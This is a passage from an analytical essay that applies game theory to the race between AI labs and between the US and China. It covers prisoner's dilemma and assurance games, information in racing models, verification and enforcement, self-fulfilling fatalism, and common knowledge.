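Now suppose that a lab racing alone would capture nearly the whole market, so that the 7 becomes 12.

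| | South paces | South races |
|---|---|---|
| North paces | 10 | 0 |
| North races | 12 | 4 |

North does better by racing whether South paces (12 against 10) or races (4 against 0). The formula for the threshold gives 4 / ((10 − 12) + 4) = 200%, but a probability can't exceed 100%. In a single play, then, North does better by racing whatever it believes about South's intentions. Both labs would still rather have 10 each than 4 each, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

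Incentives matter in the assurance game too. If the payoff from racing alone were 9, the labs would still be in an assurance game, but North would have to be 80% sure that South would pace before pacing itself. It would race even if it correctly put the probability at 70%.

People who aren't worried about AI may think the labs are in neither game, because they expect a mutual race to be better than mutual pacing. This kind of game is called deadlock, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses one. In each round, two players get 2 each if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely. Over the whole race, unsafe development is worth 68 and safe development 59, ignoring the chance that an unsafe player loses everything. Mutual caution is therefore better only if that chance is above about 13%. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% has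 no reason to want a joint slowdown, however many colleagues want one.

### Which game the AI race is

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the question to whether the advantage of accelerating against a cautious rival outweighs the danger it creates. In their model, two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The country that builds AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI. A country that holds back while the other accelerates has a chance *x*, below 50%, of building AGI first. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than *c*, and in an assurance game if it is less.

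For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 30%. A country then gains 0.2 × 80 = 16 by accelerating. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the danger lowers each one's payoff by 10, and in an assurance game if it lowers it by 20. Even in the assurance game, each country would have to be 80% sure that the other would hold back before it did so itself.

The main argument for treating the race as an assurance game is that winning is worth little to a lab that loses control of what it builds. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, compares the value of winning, *W*, with the harm of a catastrophe, *D*. If the rival has paused, a lab should pause too when the chance of catastrophe is above *W* / (*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50% if a catastrophe would be as bad as winning is good, 10% if nine times as bad, and 1% if 99 times as bad. Anthropic's Hubinger,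 who puts the chance above 10%, would therefore prefer a mutual pause to racing alone if a catastrophe would be at least nine times as bad as winning is good.

In this model, the harm of losing to a rival doesn't affect the threshold, because a rival that has paused can't win. An American who dreads a Chinese victory could therefore still be in an assurance game, though she would need more confidence that China had really paused.

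In the model, a pause is neither good nor bad, but people who expect AI to cure diseases would dispute that. One commenter objected that a leader who hopes AI will save them from ageing may value winning very highly. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and that a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, should race alone if they can.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply a similar argument to countries. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it also raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. They conclude that countries are in a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma.

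The case for calling the race a prisoner's dilemma is that the rewards are large and the racer bears only part of the harm. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the market is large enough, firms that misjudge nothing still race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes the military version of the argument, describing a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that leaders may treat falling behind as a certain, immediate loss and catastrophe as only a future possibility, and so give falling behind too much weight.

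The fact that labs are racing doesn't show which of these arguments is right. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares the labs to chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The labs could be wrong about what racing will bring them, but that mistaken belief would be about AI rather than about one another, so revealing hidden agreement would not correct it.

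Lab leaders' public statements suggest an assurance game. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic endorsed a slower pace at the World Economic Forum when asked whether they would support a pause if every competitor paused too. This is weak evidence, because a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also gain by saying it would pause, if that persuaded its rivals to pause.

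The answer probably also depends on how long the labs would have to hold back. A lab that trained for six weeks while its rivals waited might gain a few customers, but one that trained alone for three years might gain a decisive lead. So the same labs could face an assurance game over a short delay and a prisoner's dilemma over a long pause.

### What labs learn about each other's capabilities

The best-known formal model of the AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is about what teams know of their rivals' capabilities, not their rivals' intentions. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of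 causing a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, it gets 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For two such teams with a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give these risks:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | 0% |
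| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

When both teams' capabilities are public, close rivals take less care over safety. If the leader is ahead by only 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. When teams know only their own capabilities, weak teams take the big risks, but a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that knowing more generally increases the danger, but there are exceptions. For example, when enmity and maximum capability are both 0.5, the risk is 67% if both teams know everything and 78% if each knows only its own capability. More competitors can also greatly increase the risk. In the case where the table shows no risk with two teams, having five would raise the chance of disaster to 60%.

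Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this model. The state that performs better is more likely to win but not certain to, and a number called decisiveness measures how much a small lead improves its chances. If a small lead nearly guarantees victory, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge, as in the earlier model. If luck matters more, public knowledge is safer, because states that discover a wide gap compete less and evenly matched states gain little by cutting corners. In one example, the switch between these two cases comes at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning.

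Both models therefore give a reason to be careful about revealing how close the labs are to each other. They give no reason to hide how many people want to slow down, because the modeled teams can choose how safely to build but can't agree to wait. A lab that published both facts could still do harm, because its rival might be reassured by the staff's views but alarmed by the narrow gap.

Overestimating a rival's capabilities can drive a race. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. In 1957 the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. When the Americans learned in 1961 that this was wrong, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the false estimate for the American build-up, but the build-up continued after the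 estimate was corrected, and by 1965 the United States had over 1,000 missiles.

### Repeated play, verification and enforcement

Labs make decisions about pacing many times, and this can make pacing worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose North and South each pace until the other races, and then race forever. A lab that breaks the agreement gets 12 instead of 10 in that round, but 4 instead of 10 in every later one. If *δ* is the probability that there will be another round, keeping the agreement pays when

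10 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 12 + 4*δ* / (1 − *δ*), or *δ* ≥ 25%.

Pacing also depends on beliefs, since each lab must expect the other to keep pacing and to retaliate if betrayed. If each expects the other to race in every round, both will race.

The threat of retaliation works only if there is time to carry it out. Abraham and colleagues point out that building AGI might end the game, leaving no later rounds for punishment. In their model, pacing is easiest to sustain while AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, provided ordinary progress is worth more to the players than a mutual race. A lab that thinks it is one training run away from AGI has less reason to fear retaliation.

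A lab also has to notice that its rival is racing before it can retaliate. If South took two rounds to notice, North would collect 12 twice, and the required probability of another round would rise from 25% to 50%. If South took four rounds, the required probability would be 71%.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and disaster becomes possible only when the most capable AI gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, the firms can't sustain pacing (waiting for safety research to keep up). If it is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If it is high, constant racing is not stable, because the leading firm does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival races. Faster safety research makes pacing easier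 to sustain, because firms give up less growth by waiting for it.

In the moderate case, pacing can break down if firms can hide their newest models for long enough. Suppose safety research advances at half the speed of an all-out race. A firm that secretly races for six months will be ahead by three months of full-speed progress when its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could let outside evaluators such as METR follow their internal research, so that rivals would find out sooner.

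Better monitoring can have a drawback, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't restart, and its rival might be a type that never stops. Fast news of a stop makes stopping first safer, because a reasonable rival will soon follow, but it also makes waiting for the rival to stop more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh find that, with a moderate level of trust, faster monitoring can first make a plan to stop together unworkable, and only at still higher speeds make stopping first worthwhile.

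Enforcement can make pacing worthwhile even if the labs don't trust each other. Suppose a regulator imposed a fine equivalent to 5 points on every lab that raced. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing would then yield 7 against a pacing rival and −1 against a racing one, so North would do better by pacing whatever South did. If the regulator caught only 60% of offenders, the average fine would be 3 points. Racing would then yield 9 or 1, and the labs would be in an assurance game with a threshold of 50%. Weak enforcement can therefore help, but only if the labs also expect each other to comply.

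An international version would be harder to set up. Training runs are easy to hide, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* notes that no global authority can enforce an agreement, that developers can copy models, and that people may not recognise a dangerous capability until someone has built it. A national government could require access to data centres and punish offenders. Experts told Nolan that the labs want a neutral, government-backed system like this to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

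### Employees, companies and countries

North and South are whole labs, but the people who might discover that they privately agree are mostly employees. Colleagues' opinions matter directly to an employee deciding whether to speak up, because they are the people who might disapprove. A company also has to consider its investors and customers, and a government its military rivals. Agreement among employees might therefore have little effect on what companies do, and agreement among companies might have little effect on what countries do.

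Suppose that 80% of the technical staff at both North and South want a joint slowdown, and that everyone learns this. North's chief executive had thought there was a 40% chance that South would pace. She might raise her estimate to 50%, since South's staff have some influence, but not to 80%, since they don't run the company. In the assurance game she would still race, because 50% is below the threshold of 57%. In the prisoner's dilemma she would race whatever she expected South to do.

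Her investors may also be unmoved by what the staff think. According to Axios, a record one third of American wealth is in stocks tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown could cost many people money even if it made them safer.

Employees could have more influence by changing the payoffs. Suppose enough of North's researchers would quit if it raced while South paced. Racing alone might then be worth 9 to North instead of 12, and the labs would be in an assurance game, though with a threshold of 80%. Learning how many colleagues agree might make it easier to organise a threat to quit. The threat would have to be credible, and many worried researchers have so far chosen to stay.

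The employees who signed the July request to the US government said that no lab can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". They didn't blame a false belief that nobody else wants to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but were concerned about how the technology was advancing. Their request for tools to pace development makes sense whether labs are in a prisoner's dilemma that only enforcement can change or in an assurance game where they can't check what their rivals are doing.

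Two American labs could trust each other completely and still race because they feared a Chinese lab, or because their own government wanted them to. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) note that the White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and argue that the race with China isn't worth running. If they are right, American officials have misjudged the payoffs, and a survey might help by showing officials who privately doubt the race that their colleagues do too. But if officials sincerely believe that losing to China would be a disaster, there would be no hidden agreement for a survey to reveal.

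Washington and Beijing face a choice similar to North and South's. If both governments decided to pace, their labs would have to comply, whatever the labs thought of each other. But each government would have to judge whether the other would reciprocate, and would need a way to check that the other was making its labs comply.

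## The belief that the race cannot be stopped

An American official who is sure Beijing would never slow down has little reason to work out how the two countries could check on each other. If her Chinese counterpart is equally sure about Washington, he won't work it out either. A few years later, both can truthfully say that no workable method exists. Their fatalism would be self-fulfilling, because it would have helped keep the race going.

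The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) explains that Merton meant a false belief that leads people to behave in a new way, which then "makes the originally false conception come true". In his hypothetical example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because it can't pay them all at once. He mainly applied the idea to racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they thought of them as strikebreakers, and some of the excluded workers then took strikers' jobs because they had few other ways into the industry.

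The depositors in the bank run predict only that the bank will fail, whereas the fatalist about AI believes both that the race will continue and that nobody could stop it. Her behaviour can make only the first belief true. If the race went on for ten years because everyone thought it was unstoppable, their prediction that it would continue would have been correct, even though they could have stopped it.

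### What people mean by "inevitable"

Some people who say that somebody will build advanced AI anyway may be technological determinists, who think that technology follows its own course whatever people decide. If that were true, fatalism couldn't be self-fulfilling, because nobody's beliefs would affect the outcome. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) answers determinists by listing valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have mostly avoided human cloning without any explicit agreement.

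These examples are good evidence against the claim that people build everything they can. They are less reassuring about AI, because a strep vaccine gives no country power over another. A government that thinks AI will decide the next war may be less willing to delay it than a drug regulator is to delay a vaccine.

A pessimist can agree that choices matter and still expect people to keep choosing to race, and she may be right. In a prisoner's dilemma, labs would race even if everyone in them thought a slowdown was possible.

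Other people use inevitability as an excuse. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the arms-race story makes AI's current path look inevitable and helps American firms win government support. Executives who profit from a belief may still hold it sincerely, but those who would race for the money anyway would keep racing even if they learned that the race could be stopped.

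The belief that the race cannot be stopped is self-fulfilling if the race would slow once enough people dropped it. Suppose an American agency could pay for technology to check whether Chinese data centres are training new models, and that a joint slowdown would be worth 20 times the cost. The money is well spent if it raises the chance of a slowdown by more than 5 percentage points. An official puts the chance of a slowdown at 2%, which is correct as long as nobody prepares for one, and rejects the project.

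If the technology would have raised the chance of a slowdown to 30%, her fatalism was self-fulfilling. She treated the chance without preparation as if it were fixed. If the technology would have raised the chance only to 4%, her pessimism was accurate and she was right to save the money. Either way, the technology doesn't get built and there is probably no slowdown, so she will feel that events have proved her right.

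The test depends on "enough people" giving up the belief. A depositor who ignores the rumour while others withdraw their money loses her savings, and a lab that stops believing in the race while its rivals still believe may only fall behind. Fatalism can therefore be a reasonable guide for each person, even though it would be false if they all gave it up together.

### From expectation to confirmation

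Some argue that fatalism sustains the race through a loop, though each step is open to objection. In this account, people expect the race to continue, so they don't prepare for restraint. When they later want restraint, it isn't available, which confirms their expectation.

The best evidence that people expect the race to continue is indirect. In a mid-2024 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. But the survey didn't define AGI, and a researcher who expects it eventually may still think governments could delay it by decades.

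There is also evidence against this step. Many lab employees signed the July 2026 request for help with pacing, which a thorough fatalist would have had little reason to do. Some people are fatalists only about the more drastic proposals. Amodei, for example, calls a pause infeasible but campaigns for a slower pace. The loop might therefore explain why nobody prepares for a pause, but not why labs don't slow down modestly.

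This expectation may stop people from preparing, and Grace describes something like this among people who feared that AI would cause human extinction. In her experience, they were enthusiastic about making enormous efforts to overcome the difficulties of alignment, but treated the difficulties of slowing AI as reasons not to try. She calls this a "can't do attitude" and compares it to a friend who, when invited to the beach, keeps remembering other things that need doing. She was describing her impression of one community in 2022, not survey results.

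The best objection is that people often prepare for things they think unlikely, as they do when they buy fire insurance. If they didn't prepare for a slowdown, perhaps they didn't want one. Grace lists several reasons why they might not. Safety research may work better on more advanced systems, in which case it would be wiser to save any slowdown for later. A long delay could also deprive people now alive of the cures they hope AI will find. The writer Steven Byrnes expected a campaign for regulation to fail and also to turn AI researchers against the people who worry about safety. Only his first prediction is fatalistic, and the second would be a reason for caution even if regulation had a fair chance.

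In the 2024 survey, researchers who considered AGI inevitable were much more likely to agree that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. That result fits this step, but it is only a correlation. Enthusiasts may call AGI inevitable because they look forward to it, or people may come to hold both views because they are impressed by current methods. Those who considered AGI inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (about 5%, compared with 1% of those who did not), so they weren't simply complacent. An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could show a random half of participants good evidence that countries have restrained other valuable technologies, then see whether that half became more willing to work on ways to slow AI.

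The claim that restraint requires preparation is most plausible for a long pause between countries, which would depend on ways to find hidden training runs that officials can't develop in the week they need them. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, challenges this claim. She points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk, and asks whether anyone doubts that they could arrange a mutual pause if they decided to. She asks the same about reaching China's leader. She is probably right that a short pause among American labs would take little more than a few conversations, if the law allowed it. But she says little about how each side would verify that the other had stopped, which they couldn't do by phone.

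In the last step, people take the absence of restraint as proof that restraint was impossible. That inference is weak if nobody seriously tried, and would be stronger if governments had offered each other a verifiable slowdown and failed to agree. Small successes should also weaken fatalism. Anthropic's six-week delay, for example, shows that a leading lab can postpone a training run without an agreement, though not that its rivals will do the same.

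### Learning to like what is coming

Fatalism might also make people less worried. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, varied how likely people thought George W. Bush or Al Gore was to win the 2000 presidential election. Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate as more desirable when his victory seemed more likely, even if he belonged to the other party, but people without a party did not. In a second experiment, students judged changes in tuition fees more favourably when they thought the changes were likely. People who care about an outcome seem to reconcile themselves to it when they expect it.

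If AI researchers do this, some of those who think nobody can stop the race will persuade themselves that it is good. They would no longer privately want a slower pace, and a survey would correctly count them as content with the current one. Something similar may have happened to the male students at Princeton whose attitudes moved towards what they wrongly took to be the norm. Fatalism could therefore reduce the private concern that the argument about hidden agreement depends on.

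*Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) gives a reason to expect less rationalising while advanced AI is still in the future. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably just after it took effect than just before, and Americans' opinions of Donald Trump improved after his first inauguration. People already knew that both events were coming, so expecting them had not produced the whole change. These were comparisons over time, not randomised experiments, but they suggest that people do much of their rationalising once they have to live with something. Lab staff already live with the race but not with the superintelligence it is meant to produce, so they may accept the race more readily.

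None of these studies was about AI or measured whether anyone gave up trying to prevent the outcome. A worried AI researcher also has daily reminders of what worries her, which could make it harder to feel better about it.

### Is the race a fiction?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race, like a race itself, could be dangerous because it could encourage people to cut corners on safety. They also acknowledged that the talk reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of talent and China announcing ambitious goals.

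Transformer describes how American companies then used the story. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind China. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California AI safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* argued the same year that such rhetoric creates a self-fulfilling prophecy of competition.

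Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes in his 2025 essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this conclusion and adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

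Other writers reply that the race is real. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) agrees that race talk is harmful but says that an AI race "has long since established itself". The Hoover Institution (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between the United States and China will intensify as AGI gets closer.

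The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that there is a race to AGI, but that it is among American companies. They also accepted that rivalry between the United States and China over AI is inevitable for now. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the best-known advocates of racing, didn't claim in 2024 that China was already racing to AGI at full strength. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him on what could happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilises for it.

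Aschenbrenner isn't a fatalist, either. He argued that a healthy American lead would leave time for extra safety work, and that China would accept a deal on safety and non-proliferation once it could see it was losing. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the United States won, and that Washington might not use its lead for safety work. These are serious doubts about whether his plan would work. But telling him that a slowdown is possible would not change his mind, because he already expects one after an American victory.

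If race talk is self-fulfilling, as the critics argue, and American companies have been spreading it since 2017, it is surprising that China, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, still wasn't racing to AGI in 2025. Perhaps the effect is slow, or a shortage of advanced chips held China back. Or the talk may so far have been self-fulfilling mainly in the United States, by weakening regulation and attracting investment.

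### Would China slow down?

The most common fatalist premise is that China will not slow down. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, advocates of racing commonly claim that China would race whatever the United States did, and that trying diplomacy is therefore not in America's interest. Because this claim is about how China would respond to American restraint, neither evidence that China wants better AI nor evidence that it lacks a crash programme to build AGI settles it.

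China is trying to catch up. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that by early December the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In September, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), one American official said the US government considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

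If distillation matters as much as that official said, it partly undermines the fatalist premise. A company that learns from American models will have less to learn if those models improve more slowly. According to Lawfare, others rapidly copy AI knowledge, so racing ahead often speeds up competitors. An American slowdown would then slow China somewhat even without an agreement. But it would not slow Chinese labs' own work, and they might still overtake American ones.

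China's published plans suggest different priorities from those of American labs. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's main national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government had also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state programme to build AGI would need. But a secret programme wouldn't appear in a published plan, and several Chinese companies say openly that they want to build AGI. China's limited supply of advanced chips also makes its behaviour hard to interpret, because the government may seem restrained only because it lacks the chips to concentrate on enormous models.

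By November 2026, official Chinese statements had become more alarmed. Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post, quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calling this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay makes it harder to claim that Chinese leaders don't take the danger seriously, but it is weak evidence that they would slow down, since American leaders have also issued grave warnings while their labs kept building.

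The two governments have at least begun to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this.

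These statements count against the most extreme fatalism, the belief that Beijing would not even discuss limits. They don't show that either country would slow down, because a government could keep humans in charge of its weapons and still train models as fast as it can. To learn whether China would slow down, the United States would have to offer to do so if China did too and both sides could verify it. Neither government's account of the talks mentions such an offer.

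The offer could also come from Beijing. Grace points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from accepting limits, China is in an excellent position to propose them. She wrote this in 2022, and Trump's opposition to "any form of robust regulation" is one reason to doubt that Washington would now agree. A Chinese official could cite that opposition as evidence that the Americans will not slow down.

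### Misreading a rival

Pluralistic ignorance is a mistake about the views of one's own group, so the term doesn't cover an American official who wrongly thinks China will never slow down. Suppose 70% of officials in each country want a joint slowdown. Each official correctly guesses this figure for their own government but thinks that only 20% of officials on the other side agree. American officials would learn nothing new about one another's views from an anonymous survey in Washington. The race could still continue because each government underestimates the other's support for a slowdown.

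A mistaken belief about a rival is also harder to correct. A lab employee has little reason to lie in an anonymous survey of her colleagues, but a government might gain from pretending to want restraint while it catches up. American officials would reasonably doubt a Chinese survey showing that most Chinese officials want a slower pace, even if it were accurate. Inspections, or a visible halt to work at large data centres, would be more convincing because they would be harder to fake.

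A rival's intentions can also change in response to what people believe about them. If Washington wrongly concludes that China is racing and speeds up, Beijing may decide that it has to race too. By contrast, a researcher's wrong guess that only three of her colleagues want a slower pace doesn't by itself change the number who do. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" between the two countries, in which American technology controls and Chinese retaliation lead to further measures. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said America's AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

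This is the strongest case for taking self-fulfilling fatalism seriously between countries, but it also shows why announcing the truth isn't enough to correct it. China's willingness to slow may depend on what the United States does next, so there may be no fixed fact to announce. Mistakes are also more dangerous between countries than among colleagues. An employee who overestimates her colleagues' support might face an awkward meeting, while a government that overestimates its rival's restraint could lose its lead in a technology it thinks will decide the balance of power. An official is therefore sensible to demand stronger evidence about Beijing than about her own colleagues, as long as she is willing to help collect it.

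## Common knowledge and how it spreads

Colleagues are easier to learn about than foreign rivals. But a researcher who privately learns that most of her colleagues share her concern may still keep quiet, because she doesn't know whether they have learned it too. According to premise 4, making the concern common knowledge can remove this doubt.

### What an announcement adds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who all arrive at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may think she is the only one who knows. If one of them says so openly, the students learn nothing new about the instructor, but each now knows that the others know, knows that they know that she knows, and so on.

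Let *E* be a fact, such as "most of us want a slower pace". *K*₁ is the statement that everyone in the group knows *E*, *K*₂ is the statement that everyone knows *K*₁, and so on. *E* is common knowledge if every statement in this endless series is true.

Nobody can think through an endless series. In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis explained how people could have reason to believe all of it without doing so. They need a public event that meets three conditions:

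- Everyone knows that the event happened.
- The event gives everyone reason to think that everyone knows it happened.
- The event gives everyone reason to believe *E*.

They also need to know that they reason alike, so that each can expect the others to draw the same conclusions.

A survey result meets the second condition if someone reads it aloud at a company meeting, but not if each researcher reads it alone. An announced result can still fail the third condition if the staff suspect that respondents exaggerated their worries. It would then be common knowledge that someone had announced a figure of 80%, but not that 80% of respondents wanted a slower pace.

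In 1976, the game theorist Robert Aumann gave a different definition, which can be used as a test. We start a list with the actual situation and add every situation that someone in the group can't rule out. For each situation we add, we also add every situation that someone couldn't rule out if that situation were the actual one, and we continue until there is nothing left to add. A fact is common knowledge if it is true in every situation on the list. In symbols, *M* ⊆ *E*, where *M* is the set of situations on the list and *E* is the set of situations in which the fact is true.

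An old puzzle about messy diners shows how the test works. Cathy, Jennifer and Mark have eaten spare ribs, and Cathy and Jennifer have sauce on their faces. Each can see the others' faces but not their own, so all three know that at least one person is messy. But Cathy can't rule out that her own face is clean. If it were, Jennifer would see two clean faces and couldn't rule out that everyone was clean. So "everyone is clean" goes on the list, which means it is not common knowledge that somebody is messy.

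The cook now announces that at least one of them is messy, and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until everyone with a messy face has wiped it. At the first ring nobody moves. Because Jennifer didn't move, Cathy realises that Jennifer must see a messy face, and since Mark's is clean, it must be her own. Jennifer works out the same thing about herself, and at the second ring they both reach for a napkin. The cook told them only what each of them already knew, but without his announcement Cathy and Jennifer could not have worked out that their own faces were messy.

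A poll of lab staff could therefore be useful even if its result surprised nobody. Ben, the imaginary employee, already knows that most of his colleagues are worried. If he heard the figure read aloud, he would learn that they now know it too, which could make him less sure that none of them will act.

### Confirmations that may get lost

Private messages are a poor substitute for an announcement, even when many of them arrive. Rubinstein (1989) showed this in *The Electronic Mail Game* with two players whose computers exchange automatic confirmations, any of which may get lost. We can adapt his game to North and South, the two labs in the assurance game.

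Suppose there is a 49% chance that North's safety tests will reveal a serious danger. If they do, the payoffs are those of the assurance game, and a lab should pace only if it thinks the other is more than 57% likely to pace. If the tests find nothing, each lab does better by racing, no matter what the other does.

Only North sees the test results. If there is a danger, North's computer sends South a warning, South's computer confirms it, North's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Any given message has a 10% chance of getting lost. Each lab then sees how many messages its own computer has sent and decides what to do.

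- **South has received nothing.** Either there is no danger (51%), or there is one and the warning got lost (49% × 10% = 4.9%). The chance that there is no danger is 51 / 55.9 ≈ 91%, and in that case North is racing. So South races.
- **North has sent a warning but received no confirmation.** Either the warning got lost (10%), or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (90% × 10% = 9%). The chance that the warning got lost is 10 / 19 ≈ 53%, and in that case South is racing. South is therefore at most 47% likely to pace, which is below 57%, so North races.
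- **South has received the warning and confirmed it, but heard nothing since.** By the same calculation, there is a 53% chance that its confirmation got lost and that North is racing. So South races too, although both labs know about the danger and South knows that North knows.

The same reasoning applies after ten confirmations or a thousand. The lab waiting for a reply can't tell whether its own last message or the reply got lost. If each message gets lost with probability *e*, the chance that it was the lab's own is 1 / (2 − *e*), which is above 50% however reliable the messages are. The labs would have paced if the danger had been common knowledge and each had trusted the other to respond to it, but no number of confirmations makes pacing worthwhile.

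This result depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 7, a lab would need to be only 44% sure that the other would pace. North could then pace as soon as its tests revealed the danger, and South as soon as the warning arrived. Private assurances between labs are therefore most likely to fail when a lab would lose a lot by pacing alone.

More people and more meetings don't necessarily help. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on the game, finds that the result also holds for larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once. If each team in a lab discussed the pace of AI development separately, each member would know what her own team had heard but might still doubt whether the other teams had heard the same.

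### Confident enough to act

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces the certainty required for common knowledge with a minimum level of confidence, *p*. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone thinks it is at least *p* likely to be true, everyone thinks it is at least *p* likely that everyone thinks this, and so on without end.

As with Lewis's definition, a single event can support the whole series. It is enough that an event *F* has happened for which, whenever it happens,

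*P*ᵢ(*F*) ≥ *p* and *P*ᵢ(*E*) ≥ *p* for every person *i*,

where *P*ᵢ is the probability that person *i* assigns given what she knows. In words, whenever the event happens, everyone is at least *p* confident that it has happened and at least *p* confident of the fact. If *p* is 100%, this is essentially common knowledge.

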